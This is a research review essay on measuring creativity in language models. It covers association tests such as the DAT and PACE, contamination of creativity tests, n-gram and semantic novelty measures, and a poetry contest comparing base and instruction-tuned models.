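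Even randomly chosen words score well on the DAT. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) compared models' answers with random nouns from WordNet, a large database of English words, and no model family beat the random nouns at any temperature. The paper used Sentence-BERT, a neural network that embeds whole sentences and single words, because GloVe tends to inflate distances for rare words. Most families also scored higher when the prompt simply asked for words that maximise the DAT score.

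This doesn't necessarily count against the DAT as a test for people. They can't calculate 42,000 distances or pick words uniformly at random from a dictionary, so they presumably have to search memory for remote ideas, and that search may be related to creativity. A model may not need that search, because it could have memorised a good list or learned something like the word-picking program during training.

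Nakajima and colleagues' remedy is the Conditional Divergent Association Task (CDAT). It asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible but all related to a cue word. For "rock", "guitar" and "cliff" would be a good pair, because they are far from each other and each is close to one meaning of the cue. Novelty is the ordinary DAT score. Appropriateness is the average of

100 × (1 + cos(cue, word))

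over the first seven valid words, so a word at right angles to the cue scores 100 and one pointing in the same direction scores 200. Random nouns set the minimum, and a model's novelty counts only if its words are more appropriate than theirs.

Nakajima and colleagues report that smaller model families often did best on the CDAT, while more advanced ones gave more appropriate but less novel words. They suggest that training and alignment push models in this direction. Comparing families is a weak test of that hypothesis, because the families also differ in size, data and architecture.

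### What a high score predicts

If a test's scores predict how creative a model's other work is, it matters less how the model produces those scores. Schapiro and colleagues checked this for four tests, using 55 tuned models from ten companies. The tests were the DAT, the CDAT, the Remote Associates Test (RAT) and the Parallel Association Chain Evaluation (PACE). In the RAT, the model sees three words, such as "cottage", "swiss" and "cake", and must name one that links them all ("cheese"). In PACE, which comes from Qiu and Hu's *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025), the model builds three chains of 20 associations from a given word. The score is the average distance between each word and those before it in the chain. Qiu and Hu objected that nobody had validated human creativity tests for models, and found a rank correlation of .74 between PACE scores and users' votes on creative writing.

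That correlation could mean that better models are better at everything. PACE rankings also correlated at .51 with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Schapiro and colleagues therefore used MMLU-Pro to predict scores on each creativity benchmark, then correlated the part of each score that MMLU-Pro didn't predict with the test scores. Each cell in the table gives the ordinary correlation, followed by the correlation after this control. Asterisks mark statistical significance.

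| Benchmark | What it measures | DAT | CDAT | PACE | RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Creative writing, by users' votes | .49\*, .39\* | .00, .01 | .71\*, .41\* | .62\*, .15 |
| EQ-Bench | Creative writing, by an LLM judge | .76\*, .53\* | .04, .01 | .71\*, .30 | .44\*, .08 |
| Mazur | Short stories, by several LLM judges | .61\*, .68\* | .29, .39 | .76\*, .52\* | .51\*, .28 |
| Hivemind | Output diversity | .30, −.01 | .25, .31 | −.05, .07 | −.24, −.12 |
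| NoveltyBench | Output diversity and quality | .06, .08 | .25, .25 | .10, .17 | −.02, −.01 |
| Kombine | Combining unrelated concepts | .69\*, .32 | −.06, −.26 | .70\*, .22 | .58\*, .14 |
| LiveIdeaBench | Scientific ideas | .23, .20 | .05, −.04 | .44\*, .28 | .23, .07 |

(An LLM judge is a language model that rates or compares outputs.)

The DAT predicts creative writing best, and is the only test whose correlations with all three writing benchmarks remain significant after the control. Its .39 correlation with Arena is high given that the maximum possible is .49. Arena scores correlate with MMLU-Pro at .87, so even a test that predicted them perfectly would have a correlation of only √(1 − .87²), or .49, after the control. The RAT seems to be another measure of general capability. The CDAT, which was meant to fix the DAT, does not significantly predict anything in the table.

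The DAT's result depends partly on the embeddings used to score it. The figures in the table are averages over three sets of embeddings. With GloVe alone, which is how psychologists score the test, the DAT's controlled correlations with Arena and EQ-Bench fall to .29 and .31 and are no longer significant.

None of the tests significantly predicts output diversity, but the samples are small. Hivemind had scores for only 25 of the models, and the 95% confidence interval around the DAT's correlation of .30 runs from about −.11 to .62. A moderate relationship is still possible, but researchers cannot determine how repetitive a model is from its DAT score.

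The writing results have a more serious problem for studying preference tuning. Arena ranks models by which answers users prefer, and the other two writing benchmarks use LLM judges. Preference tuning trains models to produce answers that people or judges prefer, so it could raise scores on these benchmarks without making the writing more original. If the companies that tune their models most carefully also have models with higher DAT scores for some other reason, DAT scores will correlate with the writing scores. Controlling for MMLU-Pro wouldn't remove this correlation, because an exam score doesn't measure how much preference tuning a model has had.

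The models are not independent participants either, although the significance tests count each as a separate case. Sixteen of the 55 come from OpenAI and eight from Anthropic, and models from the same company probably share data and methods. All 55 are also tuned models, so the correlations do not show what tuning did to any of them.

### Five base models and their tuned versions

The paper's most useful evidence on that question is a small comparison in its appendix. Schapiro and colleagues gave the DAT to five base models and to the instruction-tuned version of each, collecting 40 lists of ten words from every model at a temperature of 1. They gave the base models the same instructions, framed as a text to continue. Besides the usual score, they counted how many distinct words each model used in its 40 lists, out of a possible 400.

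| Model | DAT score, base → tuned | Distinct words, base → tuned | Most repeated word, base → tuned (lists out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 → 84.0 | 341 → 13 | food (3) → basket (40) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0 → 87.6 | 331 → 236 | car (3) → fjord (19) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4 → 76.1 | 298 → 120 | book (7) → ocean (33) |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 77.2 → 81.2 | 351 → 15 | dog (5) → apple (40) |
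| Gemma 2 9B | 65.5 → 77.9 | 159 → 99 | cat (11) → silence (35) |
| Mean | 77.4 → 81.4 | 296 → 97 | |

After tuning, the average model scored higher but lost two-thirds of its vocabulary on the task. A researcher who looked only at the scores would conclude that tuning makes models more creative. *CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper with the same first author, uses a human reference sample with a mean of 78.26 and a standard deviation of 6.73. If those scores are roughly normal, the average model rose from the 45th percentile of people to the 68th.

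The DAT cannot detect this loss because it only compares words within the same list. Forty copies of a list that scores 81.2 average 81.2, and so do forty completely different lists that each score 81.2. This doesn't matter for a person who takes the test once, but the model changed most in how much its lists differ from each other, which the score leaves out.

The tuned Mistral model produced forty nearly identical lists. Each has ten words, and all forty together contain only 15 different words. In the main part of the study, with up to 120 trials at temperatures from 1 to 2, the model's average score had a standard error of 0.01. With 120 people, the standard error would be about 0.6. Someone who mistook the trials for participants would therefore mistake the model's repetitiveness for unusually precise measurement.

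The average gain in score is also much less certain than the average loss of distinct words. Gemma accounts for most of the gain, and without it the mean rise is 1.8 points instead of 4. Qwen's score fell. A paired t-test on the five score differences gives a p-value of about .19, so the rise could easily be chance. The number of distinct words fell in all five pairs, with a p-value of about .03, although the fall ranged from 29% for Llama 3.1 8B to 96% for Mistral and Llama 3.2 3B.

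The results don't support the idea that tuned models generally give up variety for a better score by repeating one very good list. Mistral and Llama 3.2 3B lost the most variety but gained only 4.0 and 2.0 points, while Gemma lost the fewest words and gained 12.4. Qwen lost more than half of its words, and its score fell. "Basket" and "apple" are also fairly ordinary choices.

A tuned model can also score well on the DAT without repeating itself much. Command R+, a tuned model from Cohere, ranked 14th of the 55 models and used 351 distinct words in its 40 lists at a temperature of 1, as many as the base version of Mistral. GPT-5.4, which ranked first, used 98 distinct words. Command R+'s most frequent word, "galaxy", appeared in seven lists. The study didn't include a base version of either model, so these figures don't show how much tuning changed them.

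Some of the apparent gain probably comes from following the instructions better. After writing "cat", a base model may well write "dog", because lists of nouns often stick to one subject. That could explain why Gemma's base version scored only 65.5, far below the average person. The tuned version may have scored 12 points higher mainly because it followed the prompt. In terms of measurement invariance, the constant a has changed, possibly without any change in the creative trait.

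The count of distinct words can instead make a base model look more creative than it is. Forty lists of the random nouns that Nakajima and colleagues drew would contain almost 400 different words. So the drop from 296 to 97 is strong evidence that the tuned models' answers became more alike, but it does not show that the words they stopped using were good answers. Someone would have to check which of each base model's lists followed the instructions, and then compare variety among those.

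The comparison is also limited to five models with 9 billion parameters or fewer. Schapiro and colleagues call the tuned versions "instruction-tuned" and do not separate SFT from preference tuning, so the loss could have happened in either stage. They also used only one prompt and one temperature, so it is unclear how much the results depend on those choices. The effect of naming the test in Haase and colleagues' study suggests that the choices might matter a lot.

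### No matching comparison for the Alternative Uses Task

A brief search found no study that gives the AUT to both base models and their tuned versions. Studies of the AUT in language models, including those by Wenger and Kenett, Haase and colleagues, and Moon and colleagues, mostly compare tuned models with people. These comparisons can show that tuned models' answers are less varied than people's, but not that tuning caused the difference.

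The DAT results cannot fill this gap, because the two tests correlate only moderately in people, at about .3 to .5, and *CreativityNeuro* shows that raising a model's DAT score may not improve its AUT score. The paper tests two ways of altering six tuned models to make them more creative. The first, activation steering, adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state while it writes. This vector is the average difference between the model's state when it gave high-scoring DAT lists and its state when it gave low-scoring ones. The second method compares how strongly the model's weights respond to prompts such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise", then amplifies the weights that matter for the first kind of prompt but not the second.

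On the DAT the two methods were almost equally good, putting the models at the 94th human percentile on average. When people rated the models' AUT answers blind, amplifying weights raised the originality ratings of all six models, by an average of 0.36 standard deviations, though the ideas also seemed less useful. Activation steering brought no reliable improvement. Its vector came from DAT lists, so steering may have improved little besides DAT performance. A rise of four points after tuning, in five small models, is therefore very weak evidence about how original their AUT answers would be.

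A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could repeatedly ask each base model and its tuned version for a single use of an object, so that longer lists could not earn higher scores. They could then mix the answers, have the same people rate their originality and usefulness without knowing which model wrote each one, and count how often each model repeats an idea. With enough pairs of models, and a copy saved after each stage of training, this would show whether typical answers become more or less original, whether they become more alike, and at which stage any change occurs.

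## How much of a model's apparent originality is copied?

A rater usually can't tell whether a model's clever use for a brick is new or copied from its training data. Psychologists have been publishing creativity tests, with sample answers and scores, for more than half a century, and much of this material is online. Some researchers have therefore looked for signs that models were trained on the tests, or have written new ones. Others measure originality directly by checking how much a model's phrases overlap with existing text. Overlap studies that compare base and tuned models have produced conflicting results on whether tuning makes a model's text more or less original.

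### Contaminated tests

A test is contaminated if its items, answers or scoring norms are in a model's training data. Stevenson, Smal and colleagues (2022) reported an early sign of this in *Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test*. They compared GPT-3 with 42 students in Amsterdam on the AUT, and the students' answers received higher originality ratings. They also gave GPT-3 the Remote Associates Test and several insight problems, which people tend to solve by suddenly seeing them in a new way. Some of GPT-3's responses to these "seemed to have been taken verbatim from journal articles or manuals".

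Qiu and Hu cite this as evidence that creativity tests in general are at risk. However, it was a brief remark about how the responses looked, with no count of them, and it did not concern the AUT. The two kinds of test also differ in what a model could memorise. A Remote Associates item has one correct answer, which can be learned from an answer key. The AUT has no key, but a model can still memorise uses that earlier studies printed as examples of original answers.

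Later studies checked for contamination more carefully, though in other tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models on four common psychological questionnaires. The models could recall the questions, score them, and adjust their answers to reach a particular score. *CresOWLve* (2026) used creative problem-solving puzzles in Russian and English versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 580 of them in Russian but not in English. The study then gave it a multiple-choice quiz based on altered copies of each question, in which a model that has seen the original should tend to recognise it. After allowing for Gemini's tendency to choose some answer positions more than others, the study concluded that it had probably seen the Russian puzzles in training.

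Models' training data probably includes the AUT too. Stevenson and colleagues used a book, a fork and a tin can, and put their data and rating protocols online. Wenger and Kenett reused the book and fork in 2025. Haase and colleagues took their sixteen objects from earlier studies, including one from 1960.

A base model and its tuned version share the same pretraining data, so contamination does not automatically bias a comparison between them, but it does if tuning changes how often the model gives remembered answers. Suppose raters score the model's own ideas at an average of 2.5 out of 5 for originality and the published answers it remembers at an average of 4. If the base model gives a remembered answer 10% of the time, its average is 2.65. If the tuned model does so 40% of the time, its average is 3.1. Tuning would seem to have made the model more original, although its own ideas are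 no more original than before. If the percentages were reversed, tuning would seem to have made the model less original.

A tuned model could copy more or less than its base model on a creativity test. It is better at recognising that it is taking a test, which may help it recall good answers, and its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data may include creativity questions. But if researchers lay out the prompt like a page from a test manual, the base model may continue with the manual's own answers, while the tuned model answers in its usual style. In that case the tuned model could score lower because it copies less.

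### Tests that models have not seen

The obvious remedy is to change the questions. Lin recommends checking that a model gives consistent results on parallel forms of a test, which are different versions meant to measure the same thing, because small changes can have drastic effects. In one example Lin cites, GPT-4 was 97.5% accurate on a question about a person's mistaken belief when an object was in a box, but 0% accurate when it was on the box.

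A drop like that is harder to interpret on a creativity test, because some objects are harder than others. A model may do worse on a thimble than on a brick because a thimble has fewer uses. The base model can serve as a control. If tuning raises the originality ratings by 0.5 points for published objects but only 0.1 for new ones, recall likely explains most of the gain. Researchers cannot make this comparison with the DAT, since it always uses the same question, as Wenger and Kenett point out.

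It is less clear how different a new question must be from those in the training data. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, calls purpose-written questions the gold standard for ruling out contamination, but adds that a new question may be only a minor variation of one in the training data. A model trained on many lists of uses for a brick can draw on them when asked for uses for a paving stone. The paper also notes that prior exposure has a large effect on people's performance in cognitive tests, so it would be odd to expect models to show originality without it.

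Some researchers have designed new tasks. Qiu and Hu say that their word-association test, PACE, minimises the risk of contamination. Their claim is plausible because the test starts from 110 different words and has no standard list of good answers, but it is based on the task's design rather than a measurement of contamination.

*AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) asked ten models to describe a creature from another planet. The task comes from the psychologist Thomas Ward, who found in 1994 that most people invent aliens with the basic features of Earth animals, such as legs and matching left and right sides. Three LLM judges check each description for ten features, including movement, senses and reproduction. A feature earns a point if it differs in kind from what is typical on Earth. A creature with six legs earns no point for movement, because it still walks, but one that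 rolls earns the point. Omitted features earn no points.

Each model wrote 30 descriptions for each of six prompts. Average scores ranged from 3.28 out of 10 for GPT-6 Luna to 6.55 for Ministral 3 14B. On the simplest prompt, every model scored higher than the average of 1.93 from 100 crowd workers. However, longer descriptions tend to score higher, and people paid by the task have little reason to write at length.

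AlienBench avoids the overused objects of the AUT, but it doesn't solve contamination. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen acknowledge that the models' training data probably includes Ward's task and decades of science fiction. A crystalline alien with a hive mind earns two points, although such aliens are common in science fiction. The score measures how much a creature differs from Earth animals, which is a poor guide to how much it differs from anything in the training data.

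The scores also depend heavily on the prompt. Rewording the prompt changed a model's score by a median of 1.21 points. When the prompt asked for a creature as different as possible from any on Earth, every model averaged at least 8.68, including GPT-6 Luna, which had averaged 2.16 on the simplest prompt.

The study did not compare base models with tuned ones, and AlienBench would need changes to do so fairly. A tuned model is likely to describe a creature's biology feature by feature. A base model might begin a story in which the alien hardly appears, and it would score zero on every feature the story leaves out. Tuning would then raise the score by making the descriptions more complete.

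### Counting copied phrases

A new task makes it less likely that a model has memorised good answers, but it cannot show where an answer came from. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, take a more direct approach and search for a text's phrases in a reference corpus, which is a large collection of existing text. Their basic measure is L-uniqueness. This is the share of a text's words that are not part of any run of L or more consecutive words found in the corpus. The Creativity Index adds up the results for different values of L:

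Creativity Index = uniqueness(L = 5) + uniqueness(L = 6) + … + uniqueness(L = 12)

The index runs from 0, when the whole text is in the corpus, to 8, when the text shares no run of five words with the corpus. For example, a 20-word text might contain one eight-word phrase from the corpus and no other match of five words or more. Its L-uniqueness would be 12/20, or 0.6, for L from 5 to 8 and 1 for L from 9 to 12, so its index would be 6.4.

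Searching for exact phrases misses copying with small changes, so Lu and colleagues also calculate a version of the index that counts near-paraphrases. To compare two phrases, a program pairs each important word in either phrase with the word in the other that is closest in meaning. The phrases match if the paired words are close enough on average in both directions. The corpus is RedPajama, a very large collection of English web pages.

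Lu and colleagues compared base and tuned models from three families: GPT, LLaMA 2 and OLMo. The models wrote a few paragraphs of a novel, starting with a sentence from a published book. The tuned models' index was 30.1% lower on average when only exact matches counted, but only 8.9% lower when near-paraphrases also counted. This is better understood as an effect of post-training as a whole than as the effect of RLHF, which is how Lu and colleagues describe it, because the tuned models were fully tuned. The tuned OLMo, for example, had been through SFT and DPO.

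The difference between 30.1% and 8.9% suggests that tuning mostly changed the wording. Many of the base models' phrases were close to existing ones without matching them exactly, while the tuned models used the exact phrases more often. Lu and colleagues suspect that the models learned a style that people prefer, which would fit the typicality bias described earlier. They didn't test this explanation, and SFT on conventional prose could have a similar effect.

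A matching phrase does not prove copying, because any writer might use a six-word phrase like "at the end of the day" without having a particular source in mind. Lu and colleagues accept that a match does not show that the model memorised a particular document. Like the DAT, the index also scores each text separately, so it cannot detect a model that repeats itself across texts.

Rare phrasing is also not a reliable sign of creativity. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers rate expressions in passages written by people and by models. An expression counted as creative if the writer thought it was original, made sense, and fitted its context. The researchers then measured how improbable each expression's wording was, given a model's training data. Among the quarter of expressions with the rarest wording, about 91% of the ratings were "not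 creative".

This sounds worse than it is, because creative expressions are uncommon in any text. The writers found only about 7% of the preselected expressions original. Rarer wording did raise the odds that a writer would call an expression creative, roughly doubling them for each standard deviation. But about a quarter of the creative expressions had more common wording than average, such as "Even when you're here, you're not here". GPT-5's description of a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs" used very rare wording but did not fit its context.

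Saakyan and colleagues found that in text by two OLMo models, rarer phrases were less likely to make sense in context, but they found no such relationship in human writing. If base models write more nonsensical phrases, they could have a higher Creativity Index without being more creative, and tuning could lower the index by making the text more coherent.

### A tuned model with more new phrases

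Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *Beyond Memorization* when they compared OLMo-7B with OLMo-7B-Instruct, the same model after SFT and DPO. The models answered 250 prompts for each of three tasks: finishing a simple children's story, writing a line of poetry to match an instruction, and solving a practical problem with everyday objects.

Their originality score is the share of a text's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that appear nowhere in the model's training data. A 20-word text has 16 runs of five words. The copied eight-word phrase in the earlier example contains four of them, so 12 of the 16 are new and the text's originality is 0.75.

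Since nonsense can also be new, Padmakumar and colleagues combine originality with quality. GPT-4o rates each answer from 1 to 5, and they rescale the rating to run from 0 to 1. Their novelty score is the harmonic mean:

novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

This is low if either part is low. An answer with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 has a novelty of 0.18, although the ordinary average of the two numbers is 0.5. The table gives the results for runs of five words. (The novelty column averages the scores of individual answers, so it is not the harmonic mean of the other two columns.)

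| Task | Originality, base → tuned | Quality, base → tuned | Novelty, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories | 0.374 → 0.422 | 0.766 → 0.852 | 0.477 → 0.547 |
| Lines of poetry | 0.413 → 0.705 | 0.394 → 0.617 | 0.258 → 0.594 |
| Practical problems | 0.520 → 0.559 | 0.458 → 0.620 | 0.434 → 0.560 |

GPT-4o is a tuned model and may score the style of other tuned models more highly. That could inflate the quality and novelty scores, but not originality, which is measured by a search. Originality rose on all three tasks, by a large amount for poetry and by only 0.05 and 0.04 for the other two. The paper's significance tests compare each model's novelty with that of the reference answers in the datasets, so they do not show whether these two small rises are more than chance.

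The rise is also unlikely to come from a loss of coherence, because quality improved too. By contrast, raising the temperature kept increasing the base model's originality score even after quality began to fall.

### Why the two studies disagree

Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the conflicting results could come from the choice of reference corpus. Lu and colleagues searched general web text, whereas Padmakumar and colleagues searched the models' own training data, including the SFT and preference data for OLMo. This difference may be part of the explanation, but it is not obvious how it would reverse the result. Adding documents to a corpus can never make more phrases count as new, so including the post-training data cannot have raised the tuned model's measured originality. For the corpus to explain the conflict, the web pages that are in RedPajama but not in OLMo's training data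 would have to match the tuned model's phrases much more often than the base model's. Searching both corpora for phrases from the same outputs would settle this.

The studies also differ in how they prompted the base models. Padmakumar and colleagues gave them five examples of each task, but probably gave the tuned model none. A base model prompted with five stories in a small child's vocabulary will write a similar one, full of common phrases, while a tuned model given no examples can use its own style. This would make the base model look less original than it is.

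In another of their experiments, choosing examples with high novelty scores raised the base model's originality by 15.5% for poetry and 5.5% for practical problems, averaged over runs of four, five and six words, but hardly changed it for stories. In the main comparison, the tuned model's lead on five-word runs was 71% for poetry, 8% for practical problems and 13% for stories. The choice of examples could therefore account for most of the tuned model's lead on practical problems, but much less of it on poetry and stories.

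Lu and colleagues list one instruction for all of their models: "Please write a few paragraphs for a novel", followed by the opening sentence. They don't mention giving the base models any examples. A base model may continue this as if it were part of a web page about writing exercises, with another exercise, reader comments, or text that drifts off the subject. Standard website text would lower its index and rambling would raise it, so the direction of the bias is hard to guess without reading the outputs. But some of the 30.1% could reflect how well each model followed the instruction.

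The texts also differ in length, since the novel extracts could be up to 288 tokens long while the poetry task asked for a single line. Perhaps tuned models rely on stock phrases in long passages of narrative but write unusual single lines. Padmakumar and colleagues note that the poetry task closely matches the instruction-tuning format, which could be why the gain was largest there. A short line also contains few n-grams. An eight-word line has only four runs of five words, and a four-word line has none. If lines that short count as zero, a tuned model could score higher on originality just by writing longer ones.

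The two measures can also give different results for the same text. Suppose one 100-word passage contains six separate five-word phrases from the corpus, and another contains a single ten-word phrase. Each passage has six copied runs of five words out of 96, so both have an originality of 94% by the method of Padmakumar and colleagues. The Creativity Index is 7.7 for the first and 7.4 for the second, because a longer match lowers the score at more values of L. If tuning makes a model use fewer but longer stock phrases, its originality could rise by one measure and fall by the other.

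The choice of models is a weaker explanation. Padmakumar and colleagues tested only one pair, OLMo, and they say that this limits their findings. But OLMo was also one of the three pairs in the other study, so the two studies cannot disagree simply because they tested different families. The 30.1% drop is an average, though, and OLMo's index may have fallen by less than the others'.

The prompts and the type of text are the most likely causes, since both would change what the models write. Lu and colleagues tested a broader set of models, but it is uncertain what task their base models were performing. Padmakumar and colleagues specified the task more clearly, but may have influenced the base models' style in doing so. Together, the studies suggest that tuned models use more stock phrases in long fiction, but they give no good reason to expect the same in every kind of writing.

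### Matching meanings instead of words

A model can reword an entire paragraph without repeating five words in a row. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) therefore searched the whole pretraining corpora of two families of small models, SmolLM and SmolLM2, for text similar in meaning to the models' outputs.

They split each corpus into overlapping chunks of 512 tokens and calculated an embedding for each chunk. For each model-written text, a program found the 100 chunks with the closest embeddings. A second, more precise program then compared pieces of the text with those chunks and kept the highest similarity for each piece. They divided the result by the median similarity for human-written text of the same kind. A score of 1 means the model's text is as close to the corpus as typical human text, and a higher score means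 it is less novel.

Davydov and colleagues compared base and tuned models on mathematics problems, factual questions and rewriting tasks. They kept only correct answers, or in the rewriting task those close enough to a reference text, so that nonsense would not count as novel. The tuned versions of SmolLM2 were more novel than the base versions on all three tasks. The effect was weaker and less consistent for the older SmolLM models. Using a different set of human answers for the factual questions changed the scores, but the tuned models remained more novel.

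Because of the filter, the larger SmolLM2 base model and its tuned version are compared on different sets of mathematics problems. The base model solved 394 and the tuned version 649. A small check avoided this by using 149 factual questions that both versions answered correctly. A person who did not know which model had written which answer chose the more novel one in each pair, and agreed with the automatic score 83% of the time.

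The value of the extra novelty is less clear. When the models were asked what happens if you swallow gum, the base model's answer that it is not harmful scored 4.88. The tuned model's answer that gum can block the digestive system scored 0.51, so it counted as far more novel. Both answers passed the filter, although the reference answer is that gum simply passes through.

These tasks also reward correct answers or faithful rewriting rather than originality. The study's closest task to creative writing had the models continue 1,210 existing documents. On that task, base and tuned models all scored close to 1, and tuning made less difference. The largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters. Davydov and colleagues also leave open whether SFT or preference tuning caused the effect.

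Their search also left out the post-training data. When asked how many people were in its family, the tuned model replied that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. It almost certainly learned this reply during tuning, but the reply scored as novel because nothing in the pretraining corpus was very similar. Padmakumar and colleagues did search the post-training data, but only for exact phrases. A tuned model that reworded an answer from its SFT data could therefore look original in both studies.

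## What do human judges find when they compare base and tuned writing?

A search for matching phrases can show that a line of verse is new, but not whether readers find it original. Few researchers have asked people to compare a base model's writing with its tuned versions' writing. In the most direct test, a small poetry contest, judges found the base model's poem the most original every time, although they tended to prefer the tuned models' poems. The judges compared single poems, so the contest did not measure how much each model repeated itself from poem to poem.

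### The poetry contest

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared three 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, Meta's tuned version (Llama-Instruct), and a version tuned with Tulu 3, a public post-training recipe. Both recipes combine SFT and DPO. Tulu 3 adds reinforcement learning, and Meta's recipe adds rejection sampling, which keeps only the best of several sampled answers for further training.

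The models wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, West and Potts sampled each model until they had 20 poems of the right length, then picked five at random, for a total of 15 poems per topic. Crowd workers saw two poems at a time and chose the more original, the more pleasant, or the one they preferred. Each question was a separate task so that answers to one would not influence answers to another. There were 12 contests, one for each combination of topic and question, with 60 comparisons in each. A variant of the Bradley–Terry model turned the choices into a ranking, and the top poem won. West and Potts looked at winners because people usually judge art by its best examples.

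| Contests won (out of 4) | Base | Llama-Instruct | Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most original | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Most pleasant | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Most preferred | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The coffee poem that won for originality is about adenosine, receptors and synapses, while the one that won for pleasantness begins "Rich aroma fills the air".

West and Potts also checked how pleasantness and originality correlated with preference. Averaged over the four topics, the rank correlation with preference was 0.34 for pleasantness and −0.08 for originality. The base model's poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15, the worst of the three models.

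### How much can four wins show?

If every poem had the same chance of winning, the base model would win any one contest with probability 1/3 and all four with probability 1/81, or about 1.2%. Its four wins are therefore decent evidence of a real difference. Its failure to win any of the four pleasantness contests is much weaker evidence, because it would lose all four about 20% of the time by chance.

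The base model could have won all four contests even if its typical poem was no more original, because picking the best of a small set favours a model whose poems vary a lot. Suppose the three models' poems were equally original on average, with normally distributed scores, but the base model's scores had twice the standard deviation. The base model would then write the winning poem about 70% of the time and win all four contests about a quarter of the time. The originality ranks of the other base poems would help to test this explanation, but the published results do not include them. Whether the base model's poems are more original on average or just more varied matters a good deal to someone who samples one poem, but hardly matters to someone who samples five and keeps the best.

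The correlations are also imprecise, because each poem appeared in only eight comparisons on average, which makes the rankings rough. If two qualities were unrelated, the average of four correlations between rankings of 15 poems would still have a standard deviation of about 0.13. The correlation of 0.34 is therefore probably real, while the −0.08 cannot be distinguished from zero. The judges did not seem to dislike originality or to choose poems for it.

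The contest also cannot separate the effect of preference tuning from that of the rest of post-training, because West and Potts left out the SFT-only version of Tulu that they used in their other experiments. The results cover only one base model and one very short kind of poem.

Like the Consensual Assessment Technique (CAT), the contest mixed all the models' poems into one batch and asked about pleasantness separately. But the judges were crowd workers rather than people who know poetry, and they compared poems two at a time on a named quality. West and Potts also report no figure for how much the judges agreed.

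### Original or just odd?

A judge might call a poem original because it is strange or broken, and base models often write strange text. The length filter would have removed outputs that weren't four-line poems, but it would have kept four lines of nonsense. The adenosine poem may have won partly because "neurotransmitters" is an unusual word in a poem about coffee.

The poem about sleep that won for originality uses "thy" to address sleep and reads like an imitation of nineteenth-century verse. It would not stand out in an anthology of Romantic poetry, but it did among 14 poems by language models. Ten of the 15 poems in each batch came from tuned models, and many of them resemble one another, so almost anything in a different style would have looked original beside them.

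Some evidence suggests that people do not simply rate errors as novel. The writers working for Saakyan and colleagues marked about 8% of all expressions as not fitting the context, but only 5% of those they found novel. However, these judges were professionals, and the task made them think about sense and fit as well as novelty.

The best evidence on ordinary readers comes from a 2015 study by Lamb, Brown and Clarke, whose results appear in Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025), *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* Non-experts rated 90 poems written by people. A third came from *Poetry*, a leading magazine, a third from lesser magazines, and a third from a beginners' web forum, where the researchers chose poems that had received no positive feedback. The non-experts tended to rate poems from more prestigious venues lower for quality (rank correlation −0.33)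 but higher for novelty (+0.38).

This resembles the split in the poetry contest and suggests that crowd workers can take "original" to mean more than "odd". But the editors of *Poetry* had already rejected incoherent submissions, and nobody screened Llama's poems that way. A stronger version of the contest would also ask judges whether each poem makes sense, and compare originality only among those that do.

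### What preference tuning would learn from these judges

If the choices that preference tuning learns from have nothing to do with originality, they give the model no reason to be original.

That alone would not make the model less original, because tuning favours conventional answers only if they tend to earn higher rewards. Conventional poems would earn higher rewards if they also tended to be more pleasant, but West and Potts do not report the correlation between pleasantness and originality.

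Their correlations also combine poems from three models. The pairs used in preference tuning often come from a single model, and people might prefer the more original of two poems by the same model even if they dislike the base model's style overall. Someone could check this by calculating the correlations for each model separately, though five poems per topic is very few.

Other evidence suggests that preference data favours convention. The typicality bias described earlier would have this effect, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that collecting more preference data would not remove that bias. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traces the recurring names, settings and professions in models' stories to preference data rather than pretraining text. The contest adds a plausible reason why raters would make such choices,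 but it is not strong enough to establish the cause by itself.

### Experts and ordinary readers disagree

The result might also depend on whose preferences developers collect. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reviews studies of AI writing and notes that they often find experts and ordinary readers reaching opposite verdicts. Nearly all of these studies compare tuned models with people, so they provide more evidence about judges than about the effects of tuning.

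An early example is the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, which Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Art or Artifice?* Eight writing experts helped devise 14 yes-or-no questions about a story, grouped under Torrance's headings of fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Ten other experts applied them to 48 stories, 12 by professional writers and 36 by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Three experts assessed each story. The professionals' stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, compared with 9% for ChatGPT's and 30% for Claude's.

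These models are long out of date, but the agreement figures are still useful. Experts agreed only moderately on individual questions, with a kappa of 0.41, where 0 means judges agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 means they always agree. Their total scores for a story correlated at 0.69. The study recruited experts, as the CAT requires, but unlike the CAT, it gave them fixed criteria.

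*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) compared experts with non-experts. Sixty people and 60 tuned models wrote stories of about five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The table shows average creativity ratings out of 5.

| Judges | Stories by people | Stories by models |
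|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 |

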